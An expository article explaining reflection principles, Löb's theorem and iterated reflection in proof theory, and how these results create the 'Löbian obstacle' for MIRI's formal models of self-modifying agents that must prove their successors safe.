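# Reflection Principles in Proof Theory and the Problem of Trusting Successor Agents

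## Local and uniform reflection and the limit set by Löb's theorem

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle is a set of axioms stating that whatever a given formal theory proves is true. Anyone who accepts a theory's axioms seems to have every reason to accept its reflection principle too, yet no consistent theory of ordinary strength proves its own reflection principle. Logicians have long used this gap to compare the strength of theories. Much later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, encountered the same problem while modelling a program that builds a successor only after proving the successor safe. Such a program needs some reason to rely on whatever the successor will prove. The researchers' work relies on a few theorems about arithmetic.

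### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory has a precise language, a list of axioms that a computer can recognise, and the ordinary rules of logic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and equality, the logical connectives, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every number") and ∃ ("there is a number"). Some of PA's axioms give the rules for addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x): if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(x) holds for every x. A sentence is a formula with no variable left open, so it is either true or false. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and a theorem is any sentence that ends such a list.

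Because formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, a fixed coding scheme can assign each one a number, written ⌜φ⌝ for a formula φ. We can then calculate whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, start from a formula that defines the axioms of a theory T. They use it to build the provability predicate □_T⌜φ⌝, which expresses that φ has a proof in first-order logic from those axioms.

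The predicate has the form "there is a number such that", followed by a condition a computer can check. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁ and their negations Π₁. Every true Σ₁ sentence has a proof in PA, since one can find the number and write out the calculation. A true Π₁ sentence rules out infinitely many numbers, and it may have no proof in PA.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0=1, and it is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can be used to show. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) states the theorem as the claim that no reasonable theory proves its own consistency, where "reasonable" means consistent, with axioms that a computer can list, and strong enough for a modicum of arithmetic. So if PA is consistent, adding the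 false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a theory that is consistent but unsound.

### The two schemas

It would be convenient to write down one sentence stating that every theorem of T is true. Tarski's theorem on truth blocks this, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Logicians therefore assert soundness piece by piece. Local reflection, Rfn(T), consists of the axioms

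□_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, one for each sentence φ.

Uniform reflection, RFN(T), consists of the axioms

∀x(□_T⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x).

Inside the quotation marks, x stands for the numeral for the value of x, so when x is 3, the quoted sentence is φ(3). A single axiom of RFN(T) thus covers infinitely many sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, whereas Rfn(T) has a separate axiom for each of them. This seemingly minor difference has large consequences.

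Consistency is a special case of local reflection. When φ is "0=1", the reflection axiom is □_T⌜0=1⌝ → 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, this axiom is equivalent to ¬□_T⌜0=1⌝, the statement that T is consistent. Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2014), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, count it among the weakest instances of reflection, yet by Gödel's theorem T cannot prove it. They also find it natural to accept reflection over T once one has accepted T. That seems right for a human mathematician, but it still means accepting something T does not prove.

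### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem leaves open whether T can prove some of its other reflection axioms. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T already proves φ. For example, if T proves this axiom for a statement φ about prime numbers, then φ has a proof in T, even if no one has found it yet.

The proof uses three facts about provability, the derivability conditions. With □φ short for □_T⌜φ⌝, they are:

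- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that it is one.)
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). (Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, one more step yields χ.)
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. (This is D1 again, carried out as an argument inside T.)

It also uses Gödel's method of self-reference, which yields, for the given φ, a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

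1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by the supposition.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the choice of ψ.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument uses the supposition only at line 8, and it doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ is about. Conversely, if T proves φ, then it proves □φ → φ, because anything implies a theorem. So T proves an instance of its own local reflection exactly when it proves φ outright, which makes the instance redundant.

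Pakhomov and colleagues remark that Löb's theorem is Gödel's second theorem applied to a slightly different theory. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves the contrapositive, that if φ is false, T does not prove φ. Hence T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so T + ¬φ is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ. One can add the missing reflection axioms to T, but the enlarged theory does not prove all of its own reflection axioms, and the process can be repeated without end.

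### What uniform reflection adds

Goodstein sequences show how much separates the two schemas. To build one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then do the same with the exponents, and continue until no number larger than 2 is left. We then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. We write that term the same way in base 3, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 266, which *Accessible independence results for Peano arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) made famous, has a second term of about 10^38 and a third of about 10^616. Even so, every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0.

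The reason lies in the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and further along ω^2, ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond every finite tower of ω's is ε₀, which is also the least ordinal satisfying ω^ε₀ = ε₀. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation made of sums and powers of ω, so PA can treat these ordinals as coded numbers. What makes ordinals useful here is that no sequence of them descends forever. The start of the sequence from 4 shows the connection:

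| Base | Term | Term written in the base | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3^2·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4^2·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5^2·2 + 5·2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6^2·2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

Raising the base changes the number but not the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers the ordinal. The ordinals in the right-hand column therefore decrease at every step, which can happen only finitely many times.

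Reuben Goodstein published this argument in 1944. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) recounts how close he also came to showing that number theory could not prove the theorem. His 1942 manuscript made this claim, but he removed it after the referee, Paul Bernays, objected that the theorem's general form, which allows the base to grow in any pattern, cannot even be expressed in first-order arithmetic. Forty years later, Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0" for the version described here, in which the base goes up by one each time.

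For each particular n, however, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0, because this is a true Σ₁ sentence and a long enough calculation proves it. More surprisingly, PA proves the general statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". PA cannot get this from the calculation, because it would have to prove that the calculation always finishes, which is Goodstein's theorem. *Slow Reflection* (2016) deals with the same difficulty for a related fast-growing function, using a construction that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1943.

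Gentzen's construction extends transfinite induction to larger ordinals. Transfinite induction for φ up to an ordinal α is the principle that if φ holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, then φ holds at every ordinal below α. Given φ, let φ⁺(α) be the formula "for every β, if φ holds everywhere below β, then φ holds everywhere below β + ω^α". If φ holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, then the same is true of φ⁺. Induction for φ⁺ up to α therefore gives induction for φ up to ω^α. Each use of the construction adds one ω to the exponential tower but requires a formula with more quantifiers. PA has induction for formulas of any complexity, so it can prove transfinite induction up to a tower of any given height, but no single proof in PA covers every height. Kirby and Paris found the same trade-off in Goodstein's theorem. With induction only for formulas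 with k alternating quantifiers, PA proves the theorem for starting numbers below a tower of k copies of the base with a fixed number on top, but not for towers of k+1 copies.

The procedure that turns a height into a proof is mechanical, and PA proves that it always works. Every starting number n corresponds to an ordinal below some finite tower, so PA proves that PA proves each case. If φ(x) is "the sequence from x reaches 0", then PA proves ∀x □_PA⌜φ(x)⌝ but does not prove ∀x φ(x). Adding one axiom of RFN(PA) is enough to derive ∀x φ(x). The logician Schmerl notes that some authors have viewed uniform reflection as a "formalized ω-rule", where the ω-rule infers ∀x φ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ….

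Local reflection does not close the gap. Its axioms for φ(0), φ(1) and so on add nothing, since PA already proves each of those sentences. Other axioms of Rfn(PA) might still close the gap, and ruling that out takes two steps.

Every theorem of PA + Rfn(PA) can be proved in PA with the help of true Π₁ sentences. Rathjen and Sieg give the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*. Each axiom of Rfn(PA) has the form □_PA⌜φ⌝ → φ. If PA proves φ, it also proves the axiom. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□_PA⌜φ⌝ is a true Π₁ sentence that implies the axiom.

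Second, true Π₁ sentences do not help to prove that computations finish. A computable function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves, for some Σ₁ description θ(x,y) of the function, that every input x has exactly one output y. Suppose PA + χ proves this for θ, where χ is a true Π₁ sentence. Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, replaces θ(x,y) by "χ → θ(x,y)". The new formula is still equivalent to a Σ₁ formula, it describes the same function because χ is true, and PA alone proves that every x has some y satisfying it. Choosing the least code for an output together with its witness restores uniqueness, so the function is already provably total in PA.

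PA does not prove that the function giving the length of the Goodstein sequence from n is total. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, derives this from the fact that the function eventually overtakes every computable function that PA proves total. Hence PA + Rfn(PA) does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

Uniform reflection behaves quite differently, even when restricted to Σ₁ formulas. Write IΣₙ for PA with induction restricted to Σₙ formulas, those with n alternating blocks of quantifiers beginning with ∃. Freund's *A uniform characterization of Σ1-reflection over the fragments of Peano arithmetic* (2015) shows that, for n ≥ 2, uniform Σ₁-reflection over IΣₙ is equivalent to the totality of a particular fast-growing function. For a broad class of theories, however, Beklemishev's *Proof Theoretic Analysis by Iterated Reflection* (2003) proves that uniform and local Σ₁-reflection have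 the same Σ₂ consequences ("there is an x such that for every y …"). Uniform reflection proves more sentences of the opposite form, "for every x there is a y …", which is the form of Goodstein's theorem.

### Reflection as induction

Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy worked out in 1968 how strong uniform reflection is. Their results, in the form that Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, gives them, are

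EA + RFN(EA) = PA, and PA + RFN(PA) = PA + TI(ε₀).

Elementary arithmetic (EA) is a weak theory with the basic rules for addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are bounded. TI(ε₀) is transfinite induction up to ε₀ for every formula. The equals sign means the two theories prove the same theorems.

That reflection over EA yields induction is easy to see. Let H be the pair of induction hypotheses, φ(0) and ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)). For any particular number n, pure logic proves H → φ(n): begin with φ(0), pass to φ(1), then to φ(2), and stop after n steps. EA proves that this recipe yields a proof for every n, so

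EA proves ∀x □_EA⌜H → φ(x)⌝.

Uniform reflection removes the box, giving ∀x(H → φ(x)), the induction axiom for φ. Anyone who accepts EA and its uniform reflection thereby accepts all of PA.

For the converse, PA has to prove that EA's theorems are true. The lines of a proof may be arbitrarily complex, and no formula defines truth for all of them, so the argument starts with cut elimination, which rewrites the proof without auxiliary lemmas so that only pieces of the axioms and of the conclusion remain. Because EA has finitely many axioms, these pieces have bounded complexity, and PA can define truth for formulas of bounded complexity. Induction on the length of the rewritten proof then shows that every line is true.

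The correspondence holds at each level n ≥ 1, where adding uniform reflection for Σₙ₊₁ formulas to EA gives exactly IΣₙ, a result that Cordón–Franco and colleagues credit to Daniel Leivant and Lev Beklemishev. The shift from n to n+1 comes from the derivation just given, where the formula under the box is H → φ(x). When φ is a Σₙ formula, the quantifier inside H raises the complexity of this formula by one level.

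Over PA the same method leads to ε₀. Gentzen's construction shows, within PA, that for every k PA proves transfinite induction up to a tower of k ω's. Uniform reflection then gives transfinite induction for all the towers at once, which is TI(ε₀). The converse, that TI(ε₀) implies uniform reflection, strengthens Gentzen's 1936 theorem that PA is consistent if there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. Both results replace an assumption about proofs with an assumption about an ordering, so neither justifies PA without assumptions. The Kreisel–Lévy theorem shows that uniform reflection for PA and TI(ε₀) are equivalent over PA.

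The proof of the converse first rewrites each PA proof as an infinite tree that uses the ω-rule in place of the induction axioms. This step is needed because detours cannot be eliminated from PA's own proofs, where induction may need complex lemmas. Frittaion's version starts with a tree of height below ω·2. Removing the detours makes the tree taller, roughly by one exponential for each level of complexity in the lemmas, so the height stays below ε₀. Transfinite induction along that height then shows that every formula in the tree is true, including the theorem PA proved, which is at the root.

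## Iterated reflection and agents that can approve only weaker successors

Adding a theory's reflection axioms produces a new theory, and the same step then applies to that one. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, studied what happens if we keep going, past every finite number of repetitions. Starting from a theory T, the progression is:

- T_0 = T
- T_(α+1) = T_α + the reflection axioms for T_α
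- T_λ = all the theories T_α with α < λ taken together, when λ is a limit ordinal (one with no immediate predecessor, such as ω)

The middle line can use the consistency statement, local reflection or uniform reflection. The choice turns out to matter a great deal.

### Turing's theorem and its trick

As Walsh points out, this definition does not even determine T_(ω+1). Stating in arithmetic that T_ω is consistent requires a formula that defines the set of its axioms. Many formulas define the same infinite set, and PA cannot always prove two of them equivalent, so T_(ω+1) depends on which one we use.

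Logicians therefore attach the theories to notations, which are numbers that encode instructions for building an ordinal. In the standard system, Kleene's O, a notation for a limit ordinal contains a program that lists notations for smaller ordinals that increase towards it. Each finite number has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs list finite numbers in increasing order.

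Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence θ, some notation for ω+1 gives a theory that proves θ. This sounds like a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorem, at least for Π₁ sentences. Rathjen and Sieg give the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using consistency statements as the added axioms. Let θ be ∀x ψ(x), where a computer can check ψ(n) for each n. We write a program e that takes a number n and checks ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on up to ψ(n). If they all hold, e outputs the notation for n. If one fails, e outputs the notation for λ+1, where λ is the limit notation that contains e itself. (A standard theorem of computability theory allows a program to use its own code in this way.)

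Suppose θ had a counterexample. Then T_λ would include T_(λ+1), which has the consistency of T_λ as an axiom. So T_λ would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves "if T_λ is consistent, then θ". Since T_(λ+1) has the consistency of T_λ as an axiom, it proves θ.

If θ is true, e lists 0, 1, 2, … and λ is a notation for ω. If θ is false, λ is not a notation for anything and T_λ is inconsistent. So we can't know that λ is a notation without knowing that θ is true.

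This proof does not use the consistency statements from the finite stages. Rathjen and Sieg get the same effect without a progression by redefining the axioms of the starting theory. For PA, the new definition would be "x is an axiom of PA, or x is the sentence 0=1 and θ has a counterexample". If θ is true, this formula picks out exactly the axioms of PA, yet the consistency of the theory it defines implies θ. Stage ω is the first stage in the progression where a notation allows such a definition.

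Turing knew this. In a passage that Walsh quotes, he called the completeness theorem "of no value". It would give a proof of Fermat's last theorem, then still open, but only by assuming it in the choice of notation. Turing had also considered grading theorems by depth, measured by the smallest ordinal at which a proof appears. This doesn't work either, because every true Π₁ sentence has a proof by ω+1. As *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) notes, these sentences include the consistency statements of theories much further along the progression.

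No theory reached at a single notation proves all true Π₁ sentences, since a computer could then list them. Iterating through more ordinals doesn't necessarily help. *Consistency of formal systems* (Franzen 2003) cites a result of Solomon Feferman and Clifford Spector that one can iterate even uniform reflection through all the ordinals that have notations and still miss some true Π₁ sentences.

### From Π₁ sentences to all of arithmetic

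Turing also aimed to reach all true Π₂ sentences, those of the form "for every x there is a y …", by iterating a version of local reflection. This fails for every choice of notation. Let T* be PA together with all true Π₁ sentences. The argument that T* contains Rfn(PA) also works at later stages, so if T* contains a stage of the progression, it contains the local reflection axioms for that stage. Limit stages add nothing new, so T* contains the entire progression.

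T* does not prove Goodstein's theorem, a true Π₂ sentence, so local reflection never proves it, however long we iterate. Rathjen and Sieg also argue more generally that T* cannot prove exactly the true Π₂ sentences, because a Σ₂ formula can define what T* proves, but no Σ₂ formula defines truth for Π₂ sentences.

Feferman showed in 1962 that uniform reflection has no such ceiling. If we start from PA and iterate RFN, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues found a much simpler one that also shows where the argument depends on the sentence being true.

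Whenever a sentence φ is false, there are functions that supply a witness for every existential claim in ¬φ. A computer can build a tree of finite attempts at such functions, cutting off each attempt that fails. The tree has an infinite branch exactly when φ is false. Ordering the nodes suitably gives a computable linear order L, which has an infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is false. PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ. Iterating uniform reflection along L, with one extra element on top, proves the required induction because each stage has reflection for the earlier ones, so if an earlier stage proves each case of the induction separately, the later stage can conclude that all the cases hold.

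A refinement of this construction gives exact bounds. Call a sentence Πₖ if it has k alternating blocks of quantifiers beginning with ∀. For every true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, Pakhomov and colleagues find a computable order of type ω^n + 1 along which uniform reflection proves it. For n ≥ 1, some true Π₂ₙ sentences have no proof along any order of type ω^n or less (counting only orders that PA can verify to be linear). Information can be hidden in an arbitrary computable order, even a finite one, but Kleene's O has only one notation for each finite number. The bound for O is therefore higher, at ω^(n+1) + 1, which for n = 0 is Turing's ω + 1. Notations in O for ordinals below ω^ω are enough to prove every true arithmetical sentence, and no smaller bound works.

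None of this gives a method for discovering truths. The order L can be written down for any sentence φ, true or false, but knowing that L has no infinite descending sequence is at least as hard as knowing that φ is true. Someone who wrongly assumes that L has no such sequence may end up with an inconsistent theory. Iterating reflection along familiar notations, such as the usual ones below ε₀, is much safer and gives a useful measure of a theory's strength. But Walsh notes that nobody has a precise definition of which notations count as natural.

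### A parent that must prove its successor safe

Each theory in a progression proves the reflection principle for the theories before it, but not for itself. This becomes a practical problem for a program that acts only on proofs and must decide whether to replace itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied such programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building successors with nearly the same design, including the same goals, so that the pattern repeats.

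The reason to demand proof is that small risks accumulate. If every self-modification carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, a program would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred modifications. A proof from true axioms adds no new risk at each step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't expect real AI systems to work like their model, but they argue that someone who can't solve the simple version is a long way from building a stable self-modifying AI.

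In the model, a parent A1 reasons in a theory T1 and has a goal G. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T1 that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build a successor, A0, which follows the same rule but uses a theory T0. To keep inaction harmless, let G also count as achieved if nothing of importance changes. Write Do(b) for "A0 exists and performs action b". A1 would like to reason as follows:

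1. If A0 performs an action b, then T0 proves Do(b) → G. (A1 can establish this by reading A0's source code.)
2. For every action b, if T0 proves Do(b) → G, then Do(b) → G. **(This step needs reflection for T0.)**
3. So whichever action b A0 performs, G is achieved.
4. If A0 does nothing, G is achieved as well. Therefore building A0 achieves G.

Step 2 is an axiom of RFN(T0):

∀b(□_T0⌜Do(b) → G⌝ → (Do(b) → G)).

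If T1 proves this axiom, the argument works. Now suppose the successor uses the same theory as its parent, so that T1 and T0 are both T. Let Φ be the sentence ∀b(Do(b) → G). T can show that if Φ is provable, then Do(b) → G is provable for each b, and so, by step 2, Φ is true. T therefore proves □_T⌜Φ⌝ → Φ, and by Löb's theorem T already proves Φ.

A1 can establish step 2 only if it can reach the conclusion without it, which it normally can't. T does not prove its own consistency, so A1 cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. In that case, A0 might find a "proof" that some disastrous action achieves G and carry it out. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as a reason why a self-improving system can't fully certify its successor.

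In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider giving the agent the missing axioms. Self-reference makes it possible to write down a theory that contains its own uniform reflection axioms. But one of those axioms expresses the theory's consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory is inconsistent, and an agent using it could justify anything.

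The problem also appears without self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable but still can't conclude A. It can only get the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

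Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine treat a proof of "A is provable" as a proof of A, though this would handle the present case. Suppose the machine needs ∀n A(n) and has proved that A(n) is provable for each n. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in the machine's theory S. S proves that every A(n) is provable, because either n is not such a proof, and a calculation confirms this, or it is, and then S proves everything. But ∀n A(n) means that S is consistent, which S can't prove. The parent A1 has a similar problem, since it knows that a proof will justify each action A0 takes, but not which action or which proof.

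### Why not check everything in advance?

In the argument above, A1 reasons about "every action b" at once and never considers a particular action of A0. This reflects the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

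Without the Vingean principle, the obstacle would be easy to avoid. If A1 could predict every situation A0 will meet, the action A0 will choose there and the proof A0 will rely on, A1 could check each proof and establish Do(b) → G without reflection. But then A0 would never act on a proof that A1 had not already examined. Prior checking works only for successors that are weaker than the parent in this sense, and an agent that aims to improve itself has little reason to build them.

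Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a parent that keeps running could let a cleverer assistant search for proofs, then check and approve each one itself. This seems to work well for proofs short enough to check. A program that overwrites itself, however, won't be there to check them. It can copy its proof checker into the new version, but it still has to show that whatever passes the checker is true, which is step 2 again.

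### Counting down

The progression of theories offers a partial solution. Let T_0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each T_(n+1) be T_n + RFN(T_n). An agent that reasons in T_7 has the reflection axioms for T_6, so it can justify a successor that reasons in T_6. That successor can justify one that reasons in T_5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T_0 and can't justify another rewrite by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares give this example but do not find the solution very satisfactory.

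Starting higher only postpones the end. T_ω contains the reflection axioms for every T_n with n finite, but not for T_ω itself. An agent in T_ω may therefore choose a successor in T_1000, or in T_n for any other finite n, but it has to settle on one. From then on at most n rewrites remain. An agent at ω·2 can drop to ω + n, count down to ω in n steps, and then it must choose a finite stage as before. Every rewrite lowers the ordinal, so every such line of successors comes to an end, for the same reason that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. (The infinite chains that researchers have since constructed use theories arranged in a different way.)

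Feferman's theorem shows that iterating uniform reflection eventually proves every arithmetical truth, but it does not prevent successors from being weaker. An agent has to start at a particular notation, which its designers need to know is genuine, and its successors can then only use lower notations.

The successors also lose mathematical ability, even though the agent rewrote itself to improve. If we start with PA instead of ZFC, T_1 proves Goodstein's theorem and T_0 does not. A parent using T_1 could approve an action that depends on some computation finishing for every input, while its successor using T_0 might be unable to approve it.

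### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, using a closely related design. Their agent has a fallback policy, which could be as simple as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid.

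To accept a suggestion to become a new agent of the same kind, the old agent need only prove that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the new agent does will be at least as good as its own fallback. Proving the second part requires reflection for the new agent's theory. If both agents use the same theory, Löb's theorem implies that the old agent can have the reflection axiom it needs only if it can already prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. This is absurd, because the new fallback would then be the worst policy available.

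A Gödel machine is essentially an agent of this kind whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. It therefore can't show that a new machine with the same theory is safe. It also has trouble showing that any change is strictly better than leaving its code alone, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine might accept a proof of anything, including, by luck, a proof recommending the best possible policy, which no rewrite could beat. Restricting the machine to successors with weaker theories would remove the first difficulty, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

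## Attempts to let a successor keep its parent's mathematical strength

An agent that counts down through a progression can rewrite itself only finitely many times, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. In 2013, researchers at MIRI tried numbering the theories upwards instead. The parent reasons in T_0, its successor in T_1 and so on, and each theory proves the reflection principle for the next. The theories descend in strength, but there is no last one, so the rewrites never have to stop.

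### The plain chain

The simplest definition is

T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)), for every n.

Gödel's method of self-reference lets us define these theories even though T_0 depends on T_1, which depends on T_2, and so on forever. We can write one formula for "x is an axiom of T_n" that mentions its own code. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such a definition has essentially one solution, meaning that if two sequences of theories satisfy it, PA proves that they have the same theorems.

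Every theory in the plain chain is inconsistent. If T_0 proves a contradiction, raising every index in the proof by one turns the axioms of T_0 into axioms of T_1 and gives a proof of a contradiction in T_1. PA can therefore prove that if T_1 is consistent, so is T_0. Since T_0 proves that T_1 is consistent, it also proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every T_n.

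Raising the indices takes some care, since a proof may contain calculations about one particular index. The uniqueness theorem solves this problem, because the sequence T_1, T_2, … satisfies the same definition as T_0, T_1, …, so PA proves that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems. Stiennon also gives a shorter argument. If every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, each one proves every φ, so reflection for it asserts every φ, which is again inconsistent. This sequence therefore satisfies the definition, and by uniqueness it is the only solution.

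Löb's theorem shows how general the problem is. Suppose PA can prove "for every n, T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent", and let χ be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent". If PA proved χ, each T_n would prove that T_(n+1) is both consistent and inconsistent, so each T_n would be inconsistent and χ would be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □_PA⌜χ⌝ → χ, and by Löb's theorem it proves χ.

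In a successful chain, therefore, PA must be unable to prove the general statement, even though each instance of it is true. Such chains exist. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a computable sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. But the MIRI researchers wanted uniform reflection, which is much stronger than consistency.

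### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff made each theory's reflection axioms conditional. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The new T_n consists of PA and the axioms

ψ(n) → ∀x(□_T(n+1)⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x).

Assume ZF is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check by calculation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so T_n proves ψ(n) and gets uniform reflection for T_(n+1) unconditionally. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would prove ZF consistent, so the argument against the plain chain fails for this one.

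We can show that the new theories are consistent by reasoning in ZF. If ZF is inconsistent, there is a least code n of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false and PA can verify this, so T_n is just PA, T_(n−1) is PA + RFN(PA), and T_0 is PA with n rounds of uniform reflection. ZF proves that all such theories are sound. Hence ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZF cannot do. T_0 is therefore consistent, and so are the later theories, because T_0 proves all their theorems.

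This construction gives us only consistency, because every T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let P be this claim, and suppose that PA proves P. Then we can reason inside T_n that, by P, T_(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) holds, reflection applies and ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent in this case too. Hence P holds if PA proves P. PA can carry out this argument too, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

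Every theory in the chain therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, which we assumed to be false. For each particular number, T_0 also proves that the number does not code a contradiction in ZF. An agent reasoning in T_0 would accept a plan that begins by waiting for a computer to find such a contradiction.

Albert Visser built essentially the same chain in 1988, long before anyone considered it for self-modifying agents. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce the construction and point out that Visser's theories also prove false Σ₁ sentences.

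### The procrastination paradox

Replacing ψ(n) with a cleverer condition couldn't make the theories sound, as an argument about a button shows. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave the same choice to a copy of itself at the next step. As Fallenstein and Soares describe it, the agent reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step the copy will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. If the agent can rely on the copy's proofs, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. Every later copy reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

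Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong turned this into a theorem about chains. Let agent n reason in T_n, and let it press the button unless T_n proves that a later agent will. Self-reference gives a formula P(n), for "agent n presses the button", such that PA proves

P(n) ↔ ¬□_T(n)⌜∃k>n P(k)⌝.

T_n now proves ∃k>n P(k), which says that some agent after n presses the button, by considering two cases. If P(n+1) is true, agent n+1 presses it. If P(n+1) is false, T_(n+1) proves that some agent after n+1 presses it, and by reflection one does. Agent n therefore does not press. This holds for every n, so every P(n) is false, and the sentence ∃k>n P(k) that each T_n proves is false too.

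The ordinary natural numbers are therefore not a model of any theory in the chain. If the theories are consistent, they have models, but only nonstandard ones, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. In such a model, someone presses the button at a time indexed by one of these extra numbers, after every ordinary time step.

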